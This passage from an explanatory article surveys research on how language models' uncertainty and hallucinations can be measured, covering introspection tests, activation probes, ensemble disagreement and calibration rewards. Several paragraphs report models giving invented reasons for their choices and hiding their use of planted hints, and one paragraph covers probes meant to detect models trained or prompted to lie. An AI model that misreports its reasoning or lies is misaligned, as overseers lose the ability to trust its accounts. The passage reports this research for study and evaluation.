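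Feedback is not always enough, because the model still has to correct the error. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites research on "feedback friction", which found that models struggle to make full use of outside feedback. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) uses this point to design a test of small models, on the grounds that a model that can't improve even with access to the right answers won't improve without them.

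### Reporting internal states

When a model says how it reached an answer, it may be reporting a real internal process or inventing a plausible story, and conversation alone cannot show which. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this by finding the activation pattern that represents a known concept, adding it to a model's activations and testing whether the model's reports reflected the change. The prompt doesn't contain the concept, so the model cannot find it there.

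In some scenarios, models detected the added concept and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best, although the results also depended on post-training. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted text as though the model had written it, and some models could distinguish it from their own output by using a record of their earlier intentions. Kadavath and colleagues had noted in 2022 that language models typically have no explicit way to make this distinction.

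*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) follows Lindsey in setting four conditions for counting a report as introspective:

1. It describes the internal state correctly.
2. It changes when that state changes.
3. It doesn't depend on the model reading its own earlier output.
4. It draws on a representation of the state itself, rather than translating the state directly into words.

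The paper's experiments change a model's activations while leaving the visible text the same. The paper concludes that the model's resulting reports are consistent with a functional form of metacognition.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) offer simpler explanations for two earlier results. In the first kind of test, a model predicts labels derived from its own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well, so the task doesn't require access to anything internal. In the second, a model tries to detect tampering with its activations. Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably distinguish such tampering from changes to the input, which suggests that they notice something odd without knowing that it is internal. This weakens the case for introspection but doesn't by itself explain how a model could name the concept that Lindsey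 added.

Models' explanations of their own choices are also unreliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which the right option always came first in the examples. Models learned to choose the first option but gave other reasons for their choices. In another experiment, models used hints planted in the prompt but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. However, Binder and colleagues, cited in the survey, trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it outperformed outside observers. This suggests the model has some access to information that its behaviour alone does not reveal. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed.

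Newer models may be better at this. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites a recent study which found that GPT-5 can describe its decision processes about as well as people can, while GPT-4o could not. That is a modest standard, since people in classic psychology experiments confidently gave demonstrably false reasons for their choices.

Even reliable introspection of this kind might not reduce hallucination. Detecting a concept a researcher has added is different from detecting that a birthday is wrong, and a false belief may look the same as a true one inside the model.

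### Does self-reflection improve with scale?

Larger models are generally better at predicting their own accuracy, although size is not the only factor. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with model size. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had a calibration error of 9 points, compared with 34 for the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though a single human tester was better calibrated than any model. But on MMLU, the confidence ratings of GPT-oss-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, separated right answers from wrong ones much better than GPT-5.4's did. On the satellite questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than the larger Opus 5.5. Differences in post-training may explain these reversals.

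Yona and colleagues argue that most gains in factual accuracy have come from teaching models more facts rather than from making them better at detecting gaps in their knowledge. Moran and Whiting's results support a version of this view, because the models they tested mostly identified which questions were hard for models in general. But AUROCs of around 0.8 show that large models can predict their own errors better than chance.

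Introspection also seems to improve with scale in the artificial tests used so far. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. The smallest performed no better than chance, the ability appeared at 2 to 3 billion parameters, and it generally increased with size after that. Given Singh and colleagues' objections, it is uncertain how much of this is real self-knowledge.

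The complaint that models are poor at self-reflection is most justified when they try to correct their answers without outside feedback. Larger models may be better reviewers, but they also start with more right answers that a revision could make wrong, and fewer easy mistakes to fix. Asking "are you sure?" may therefore give a useful warning that an answer could be wrong, but it does not reliably improve the answer.

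## Reading uncertainty from a model's internal activations

A model's stated confidence depends on its choice of words, which post-training influences. Researchers with access to the network can instead use its activations, the list of numbers that each layer produces for every token and passes to the next layer. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to estimate how likely an answer is to be right.

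### How to build a probe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, followed a common recipe:

1. Ask the model a set of questions with known answers.
2. Record the activations at one layer and one token of each reply, as a list of numbers *h*.
3. Label each reply right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from *h*.
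5. Repeat for other layers and tokens, and keep the combination that works best on a separate set of questions.

The usual classifier is logistic regression:

confidence = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Fitting finds a constant *b* and a list of weights *w*, one for each activation. The term *w*·*h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are only three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.6 and a constant of −0.2. Adding the constant to *w*·*h* gives 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.8, which the sigmoid converts to a confidence of 69%.

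A probe adds very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. A small model such as Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations per token at each layer, so the probe needs about 2,300 multiplications, while the model needs over two billion to write one token. Semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. Most of the effort in building a probe goes into collecting graded answers to train it. Users of closed models can't build one, because developers don't reveal the activations.

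How well a probe works depends heavily on which token it reads. Orgad and colleagues found that probes work best at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table shows the probes' AUROCs for two small chat models.

| Method | Trivia, Mistral 7B | Trivia, Llama 3 8B | Maths, Mistral 7B | Maths, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
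| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

A probe at the end of the question runs before the model has written anything, so it can only estimate whether the model will be able to answer. The best layers to probe are usually in the middle or later part of the network. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found them at layers 13–18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral models and layers 19–25 of 28 in a Qwen model.

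### Predicting semantic entropy from a single pass

*Semantic Entropy Probes* trains probes to predict semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among a model's repeated answers, so it doesn't need graded answers. For each training question, the method records the activations from one answer, then samples ten more answers and computes their semantic entropy. It splits the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups at the threshold that makes the entropy values within each group as similar as possible. The probe is a logistic regression that learns to predict a question's group from the activations. After training, it needs only one answer per question.

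These probes separated high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs from about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and question set. They did nearly as well using only the activations at the last token of the question, so a system could decline a question it is likely to be uncertain about before generating any text. Some of the highest scores are misleading because they came from a biomedical set with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to such questions can't vary much in meaning, so a probe could score well just by recognising the question type.

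Another experiment suggests that the probes detect more than question type. The researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, even though it was trained on questions without such passages.

These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on graded answers when the test questions resembled the training questions. On unfamiliar question sets, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher. They were still less accurate than semantic entropy itself, and they will tend to miss the same consistent errors that it misses.

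### Catching invented names as the model writes

A long answer may contain dozens of names, dates and references, only some of them invented, so a single score for the whole answer is of little use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) trains probes that score every token as the model writes it.

For training data, Obeso and colleagues had models write detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, academic references and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They counted the last two as hallucinated. The labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and when the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged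 16% of the unchanged items.

The probe applies the logistic formula to each token, and an item's score is the highest among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the "02" in a false birth year of 2002. A second version also trains adapters, which are small additions to the network's layers. These improve detection but can change what the model writes. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

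| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were not trained on the medical or mathematical questions. Their good result in mathematics is surprising, since wrong solutions there rarely involve invented names. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

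Even the best probe misses many hallucinated items. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine items, it found 72% of the hallucinated ones in long factual answers. In an answer with 40 genuine items and 10 hallucinated ones, a reader would see about 11 warnings, 7 of them justified, and about 3 hallucinated items would go unflagged. The method is also not designed to detect false relations between real things, such as "Marie Curie was born in Paris."

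A probe can also check text that another model wrote. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model's answers through a different model and its probe, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than with the first model's own probe. Probes on larger models were better detectors. *Grounding Probes* (2026) likewise used a separate "observer" model to detect statements that a source document did not support. This approach is convenient for checking closed models, but its success makes it less likely that probes mainly detect information about errors that exists only inside the model that made them. Much of the signal may come from a claim's plausibility, which any model reading the text could represent.

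### How a familiar name can lead to invention

Probes show that activations predict errors, but not how the model uses those activations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers tried to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses them. They identified features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how one feature strengthens or suppresses another.

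Researchers found that the model they studied declines to answer by default, because a group of "can't answer" features is active when a user asks a question. If the question is about somebody well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features activate and suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers. The made-up name Michael Batkin does not activate the "known entity" features, so the model replies that it lacks the information. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

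The same failure happens without the researchers' intervention when a name is familiar but the model has no relevant facts about the person. The familiar name suppresses the "can't answer" features, and the model produces a plausible answer. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

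*Do I Know This Entity?* found similar signals for known and unknown athletes, films and other subjects. Strengthening the signal for unknown subjects made a model refuse questions about known ones, while strengthening the signal for known subjects made it invent details about unknown ones. These interventions are stronger evidence than a probe's score because they show that the signals affect the model's behaviour. However, Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that the method itself may produce some of the mechanisms it finds.

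### Do probes read truth or the type of question?

A probe could score well by detecting only the model's familiarity with a subject, not whether its answer is true. It could also rely on the topic, which would work on a test that mixes subjects but fail on a test about a single subject.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) demonstrated this kind of failure in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained probes on a LLaMA model's activations as it read simple true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. On scientific facts, a topic absent from the training data, a probe on the last layer was 83% accurate. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 41%, worse than chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" entirely would get about 17%, so this one seems to have partly ignored it. Adding the original facts and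 some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in the training statements.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether probes trained on one dataset worked on others, using ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and film reviews. Most probes did better than chance on datasets they had not seen, but a method that used only the model's output scores usually did just as well. The probes beat that method mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truth instead of a universal one.

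One reply is that the problem comes from the training data rather than the model. If correct answers tend to be shorter, a probe may learn to detect length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word alone could predict the label. They trained the probes only on TriviaQA. The table compares these probes' AUROCs with those of ordinary probes trained on right-or-wrong labels.

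| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Added word | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Added word | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Added word | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The new probes did better in five of the six tests on unfamiliar datasets. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that models encode a transferable signal of correctness. However, their probes could still have used answer length as a shortcut. If short answers are more often right, "True" will usually be the correct label after a short answer and "False" after a long one, and the probes were flexible enough to combine length with the label. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which may explain part of the difference in performance. All three datasets test factual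 recall, so the result is compatible with the skill-specific signals that Orgad and colleagues describe.

Other tests from 2026 disagree about how much accuracy probes lose on new data:

- *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other datasets. They scored 5 to 16 points lower than probes trained on those datasets, but 20 to 30 points higher than methods based on token probabilities.
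- *TriLens* (2026) measures how spread out the model's next-token prediction is at each layer. Its average AUROC fell only from 0.91 on familiar benchmarks to 0.85 on unfamiliar ones, while that of a standard probe fell from 0.78 to 0.68.
- *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained on two question sets and tested on a third. Neither its own method nor a standard probe transferred reliably, probably because the sets differed in answer format and type of error.

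The better results for *TriLens* and semantic entropy probes suggest that a model's uncertainty may be easier to read across datasets than the correctness of its answers, because correctness, unlike uncertainty, also depends on facts outside the model.

Lie detection is a related problem, though a lie requires the model to represent the truth and say something else. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating right from wrong answers given by the same character. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that activation probes did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

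For now, a probe needs testing on the kind of question it will be used on. A hospital or law firm could still benefit from a probe trained on graded answers to its own questions, even if it would be useless elsewhere.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling an association, and so may look much the same for a correct answer and a hallucination. They give "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of a correct answer and "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" as an example of a hallucination. Both may come from the same strong association between Obama and Chicago in the training text.

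To test this, they gave two models 12,293 factual statements to complete. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the network and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the prediction changed more than it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated if it didn't. An invented birthplace for an obscure person is an example of an unassociated error.

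For Llama 3 8B, detection methods had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Some of this difference follows from the definition of associated errors, which selects errors that resemble correct answers internally. But interventions that the researchers did not use to sort the errors also showed that the model processes associated errors and correct answers similarly.

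Associated errors are most common for well-known subjects. They made up about 29% of errors about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, compared with about 1% for those with the fewest. A detector could therefore do well on a test of mostly obscure names but miss many of the errors people encounter when they ask about famous ones. Training a model to refuse also works less well for associated errors. When Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse while keeping its correct answers, it refused in 82% of unassociated cases but only 33% of associated ones.

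A model's activations can help identify a correct answer even when the model usually gives a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to pick the one most likely to be right. For Mistral 7B, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including some where the model was mostly wrong but occasionally right. Because the 30 answers were all to the same question, a probe that detected only the question's topic or difficulty could not have chosen between them. This is good evidence that probes can detect something about the answer itself, at least on the kind of question they were trained on.

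The probe can't help in this way if the right answer never appears among the samples. Identifying such questions is also hard. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising questions that drew many different answers. Yona and colleagues call errors made with real internal confidence "honest mistakes" and argue that only better knowledge can fix them.

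## Measuring uncertainty by comparing several models

A model's repeated answers may vary as much on an ambiguous question as on one it cannot answer. An ensemble, a group of models that answer the same question, may help to distinguish these cases. Well-trained models should all divide their probability among the same answers when a question is ambiguous, but each may guess differently when they lack the fact.

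### Splitting entropy into two parts

Averaging the probabilities of all the models in the ensemble, known as its members, gives a pooled prediction. Its entropy has two parts:

entropy of the pooled prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The average entropy is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Depeweg and colleagues formalised this split in 2018. In information theory, the disagreement is a mutual information. It measures how much one would learn about the answer, on average, by finding out which member to believe.

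The table shows three cases with two members and two possible answers, A and B. Entropies are in nats.

| Members' probabilities for A | Pooled entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

In both of the first two rows, the pooled prediction is 50% for each answer, so its entropy is 0.69 whether the two models are each 90% sure of opposite answers or both undecided. The disagreement between the models distinguishes these cases, since it is 0.37 in the first and 0 in the second.

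But models can lack knowledge without disagreeing, because ignorance doesn't always lead them to different predictions. If neither model knew whether "kichwa" meant head or tail, the formula would class their uncertainty as aleatoric, although it is epistemic. In the third row, both models may be wrong about A.

### How disagreement changes with model size

The standard way to build an ensemble is to train several networks separately, from different random starting points. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of the members' ignorance such an ensemble reveals. They show that for a calibrated model, the pretraining loss above the irreducible minimum, which even a perfect model would have, equals its average epistemic uncertainty. They then divide this reducible loss in two:

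average member loss − irreducible loss = spread + (ensemble loss − irreducible loss)

The spread of the models' predictions is how much the loss falls when those predictions are pooled, and it is zero if the models all agree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this spread the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. The invisible part is the reducible loss that remains after pooling, including errors that all the models share.

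They measured the spread in 72 ensembles of public models, with 7 million to 671 billion parameters per member, and in small models that they trained themselves. To make it less likely that the public models had seen the test text in training, they used web pages collected in August 2026. The spread shrank as a power law:

spread ∝ *N*^(−γ)

The spread is proportional to *N*^(−γ), where *N* is the number of parameters per member and γ (gamma) was between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a tenfold increase in size reduces the spread by 17% to 37%. The invisible part shrank faster, with exponents of 0.17 to 0.33, so a tenfold increase reduces it by 32% to 53%.

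The table shows the result for Delphi, a family with three separately trained models at each size. Losses are in thousandths of a nat per byte of text.

| Parameters per model | Reducible loss | Visible part | Invisible part | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 447 million | 331.4 | 30.9 | 300.5 | 9% |
| 9.7 billion | 112.5 | 16.2 | 96.3 | 14% |

The larger models disagree about half as much, but their disagreement captures a larger share of their reducible loss, the part that further learning could remove. In all the ensembles whose members differed only in their random seeds, that share was between 5% and 15%. At least 85% of the reducible loss therefore produced no disagreement, so agreement among the members was weak evidence that they were right.

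These shares depend on an estimate of the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. The table uses the highest plausible value, and lower values would make the visible shares smaller. The visible share grew with model size throughout the range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues considered plausible, but for the public models it would shrink with size if the irreducible loss were zero. Extrapolating their main estimates to a trillion parameters gives visible shares of 13% to 33%, so most of the reducible loss would still be invisible.

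Disagreement between models can still help locate errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth, then tested how well different scores predicted where in a text smaller models made the largest errors. For the largest ensembles in four public model families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in error, compared with 10% to 27% for a single model's entropy, but entropy did better in the researchers' own small models.

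All these tests measure how well models predict ordinary text, where much of the loss comes from wording rather than facts. The visible share could be quite different for false answers to factual questions.

*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* studied similar questions a year earlier, mostly with image classifiers. Disagreement generally fell as a power law as the training data grew, but so slowly that the researchers thought a meaningful amount would remain even with large datasets. Model size had a less consistent effect. As models grew, disagreement fell slowly in one type of image network, but in another it rose or stayed flat depending on the method. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that these laws describe only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty.

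The earlier paper also fine-tuned a language model, Phi-2, on different amounts of data, and its measured uncertainty stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that pretraining on vast amounts of text had already saturated the model. Another possible reason is that their method varied only a small set of added weights, so it could not capture uncertainty about anything stored in the rest of the network.

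### What cheap ensembles miss

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so researchers often make several versions of one model instead. In late branching, they train a single model partway, then train copies of it on the remaining data, each in a different order. In a LoRA ensemble, they freeze a trained model's weights and train several small sets of additional weights, called adapters.

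Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that both methods lose much of the disagreement between independently trained models. For late branching, the loss followed another power law:

share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445

Members that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement found between independent models, and those that separate for only the last 10% would lose about 82%. When two models shared 62.5% of their training, LoRA pairs kept only 9% to 18% of this disagreement, compared with 25% to 38% for ordinary copies. These experiments used models with at most 170 million parameters. Members of a typical LoRA ensemble built on a chatbot share all of their pretraining, so they may keep even less.

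Training the members to disagree did not solve the problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded one member for disagreeing with another, the spread more than doubled. But the members' average loss rose by nearly as much or more, so the extra disagreement came mainly from making the models worse.

The same concern applies to any method that makes small changes to one trained model, such as adding noise or randomly switching off parts of the network. If the model learned a false birthday in pretraining, most of its variants will probably repeat it. Their agreement would then be as misleading as getting the same wrong answer from the original model ten times.

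LoRA ensembles can still detect other kinds of doubt. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) points out that averaging the members hides their disagreement, because five adapters that are each confident in a different answer can have the same average as five that are unsure. Its method keeps the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gives each answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. If the adapters give Paris 60% to 80% and Lyon 10% to 30%, the system answers "Paris". If the ranges overlap, as with 40% to 80% and 15% to 55%, it returns both cities.

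On multiple-choice questions, this system committed to one answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the text supplied with the questions, the rate at which it committed to one answer fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. Adapters can evidently differ in how they use confusing evidence, but this does not show that their answers would differ when the model they share has stored a false fact.

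### Uncertainty in a network's weights

Ensembles are closely related to Bayesian methods, which treat the network's weights as uncertain. Many settings of the weights might fit the training data almost equally well. A Bayesian method gives each setting a probability and measures how much the prediction varies among the plausible ones. An exact calculation is impossible for a large network, so researchers use shortcuts such as the Laplace approximation. It starts from one trained network and assumes the plausible weights form a bell curve around that network's weights. The curve is narrow in directions where changing the weights sharply raises the training loss, and wide where the loss barely changes.

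Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, keep only the few directions in which the loss curves most steeply. Their method has four steps:

1. Find these directions in the trained network.
2. Calculate how far the weights could plausibly move along each one.
3. Draw many random settings of the weights within that range.
4. Run the network with each setting and measure how much its output varies.

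The second step uses this formula:

variance = 1 ÷ (β × curvature + 1 ÷ prior variance)

The prior variance measures how uncertain the weights would be without any data, and β (beta) sets how heavily the training data count. In a standard Bayesian calculation, β grows in proportion to the number of training examples. If the curvature and prior variance are both 1, raising β from 100 to 100,000 cuts the variance from about 0.01 to 0.00001. The steepest directions then contribute almost no uncertainty, so the method needs many flatter ones to produce realistic error bars. Edeling and Coveney keep β fixed however much data there is.

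The researchers tested this on a small curve-fitting problem, adding directions until their 90% intervals contained at least 90% of a held-out sample. Their version needed two directions, while the standard one needed 31. For a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete, theirs needed three, while the standard version still covered only about 60% of the sample with 50. The tests show how few directions their version needs. They don't independently confirm its coverage, since the researchers added directions until they reached the target.

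With β fixed, the results on the curve-fitting problem hardly changed when the training data grew from 50 examples to 1,000. This makes the estimate hard to interpret as epistemic uncertainty, which more data should reduce.

The test most similar to a chatbot used a network that writes molecules as strings of characters. The network has 1.6 million weights, while DeepSeek-V3 has about 400,000 times as many. Varying the weights along one direction cut the number of chemically valid strings from 8,692 to 6,863 out of 10,000, and varying them along three directions cut it to 4,435. This shows that the output is sensitive to those weights, but not that the sensitivity can identify wrong answers.

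Edeling and Coveney leave fine-tuned language models to future work, though they note that an earlier method, Laplace-LoRA, improved calibration by applying the Laplace approximation to adapters. Highfield, a co-author of Coveney's, gives a sympathetic account of the new method in *How Science Works* (2026), but says nobody has yet shown that it can detect a chatbot's hallucinations. The method may also miss much of the disagreement that independently trained networks would show, because it explores only weights close to those of one trained network.

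### Checking one model against others

Many developers have already trained large models separately, so a user can build a diverse ensemble without training anything. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this to look for errors that a model repeats every time. They measure how similar answers are in meaning on a scale where identical answers score 1:

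own variation = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

Cross-model disagreement is a model's total uncertainty minus the variation among its own answers. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and that answer's average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.3. The model's own variation is 0, so sampling it repeatedly would not reveal the error, but its total uncertainty is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, all of it from cross-model disagreement.

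Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including factual questions, translation and summaries. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, so both methods used ten answers. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than own variation on every task, by up to 0.15. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

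The method also worked on the errors it was designed to catch. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation, cross-model disagreement was significantly higher for the wrong ones. But cross-model disagreement alone was a poor replacement for repeated sampling. When the models declined to answer the 20% of trivia questions with the highest uncertainty, their accuracy on the rest was 69% when uncertainty was measured by each model's own variation, 62% when it was measured by cross-model disagreement, and 70% when it was measured by the total of the two.

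Disagreement between models can also be a false alarm. Two good summaries of the same article may have little in common, and the method worked poorly on summaries. A correct answer can also look doubtful when only one model gets it right, for example if one model correctly names the winner of an obscure prize and the other four name other people. Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right.

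The opposite problem arises when all the models make the same mistake. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, and Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data can make disagreement underestimate epistemic uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy after declining the most uncertain 20% of questions was 73% with total uncertainty and 75% with the model's own variation. Total uncertainty still did better when averaged over all cut-offs, so comparing models was still useful.

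### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated in free text?

Hamidieh and colleagues call the variation among a single model's answers aleatoric uncertainty, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes semantic entropy the same way. This label is misleading for factual questions. DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai's birthday varied because the model lacked information about a fixed fact, which is epistemic uncertainty. Adding disagreement between models to this variation can still help detect errors, even if the two measures do not correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

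Separating aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity) from epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge) is hard even for classifiers with a fixed list of labels. *Position* (2025) cites experiments in which the aleatoric score recognised unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic score, though unfamiliarity should be a sign of missing knowledge. The epistemic score predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as the aleatoric score, though disagreement should be a sign of ambiguity. The paper concludes that no exact split is possible. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither of the two methods it tested fully separated the two kinds of uncertainty, but that ensembles trained from scratch came closest.

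Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that, under the entropy formula, small ensembles cannot produce some combinations of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a two-member ensemble gives one of two possible answers a pooled probability of 90%. The members disagree most if one gives that answer 100% and the other 80%. Even then, disagreement (the epistemic part) is only 0.07 nats and average entropy is 0.25, so most of the uncertainty has to count as aleatoric. With ten members, nine could give the answer 100% and one could give it 0%, and all 0.33 nats would count as disagreement. This limit helps explain why measured epistemic uncertainty shrinks as models become larger and more confident, and why it is useful to add members.

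An imperfect split between the two kinds of uncertainty can still be useful. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that they often cannot be cleanly separated, but notes that the formula has worked well for choosing which examples to label, recognising unfamiliar inputs and finding misclassified ones. Free text is harder because most requests to a chatbot have many acceptable replies. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work showing that estimates of epistemic uncertainty become almost random when the task itself is substantially ambiguous.

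Differences in wording also complicate the comparison. Manchingal and colleagues found that adapters often disagreed on how to begin an answer, even on whether to use a capital letter, while agreeing on its content. Grouping answers by meaning removes some of this disagreement, but the result then depends on how the answers are grouped. Ou and colleagues consider the two-way split too crude for language models and propose four sources of uncertainty: the prompt, the model's parameters, its token probabilities and the way the software picks tokens. This may help a developer find where the variation comes from, but the developer still cannot tell from varied answers whether the model lacks a fact.

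Training a model to separate the two kinds of uncertainty has worked better. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network to predict the model's errors and another to predict ambiguity, using different labels for each. On five benchmarks, this made the two scores much less correlated without reducing accuracy. The ambiguity labels came from sources such as disagreements between human annotators. Developers could collect similar labels for ambiguous questions to a chatbot, but someone would have to decide which of the many possible answers to each question are acceptable.

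## Training models to report calibrated confidence

Rewarding a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one makes it overconfident, because the reward doesn't depend on how sure the model was. Some researchers now have the model state its confidence with every answer, and base the reward on both that confidence and whether the answer is correct. Others give a higher reward for abstaining than for a wrong answer. Both approaches reduce confident errors, but a model trained this way can still be sure of something false.

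### A reward for accuracy and honesty

Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the reward subtracts the gap between its stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The model loses 0.42 on average if it states 70% but only 0.30 if it states 100%, so this reward encourages overconfidence. Squaring the gap gives the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, under which the model loses least on average by stating 70%.

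Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this penalty from the ordinary reward for a correct answer:

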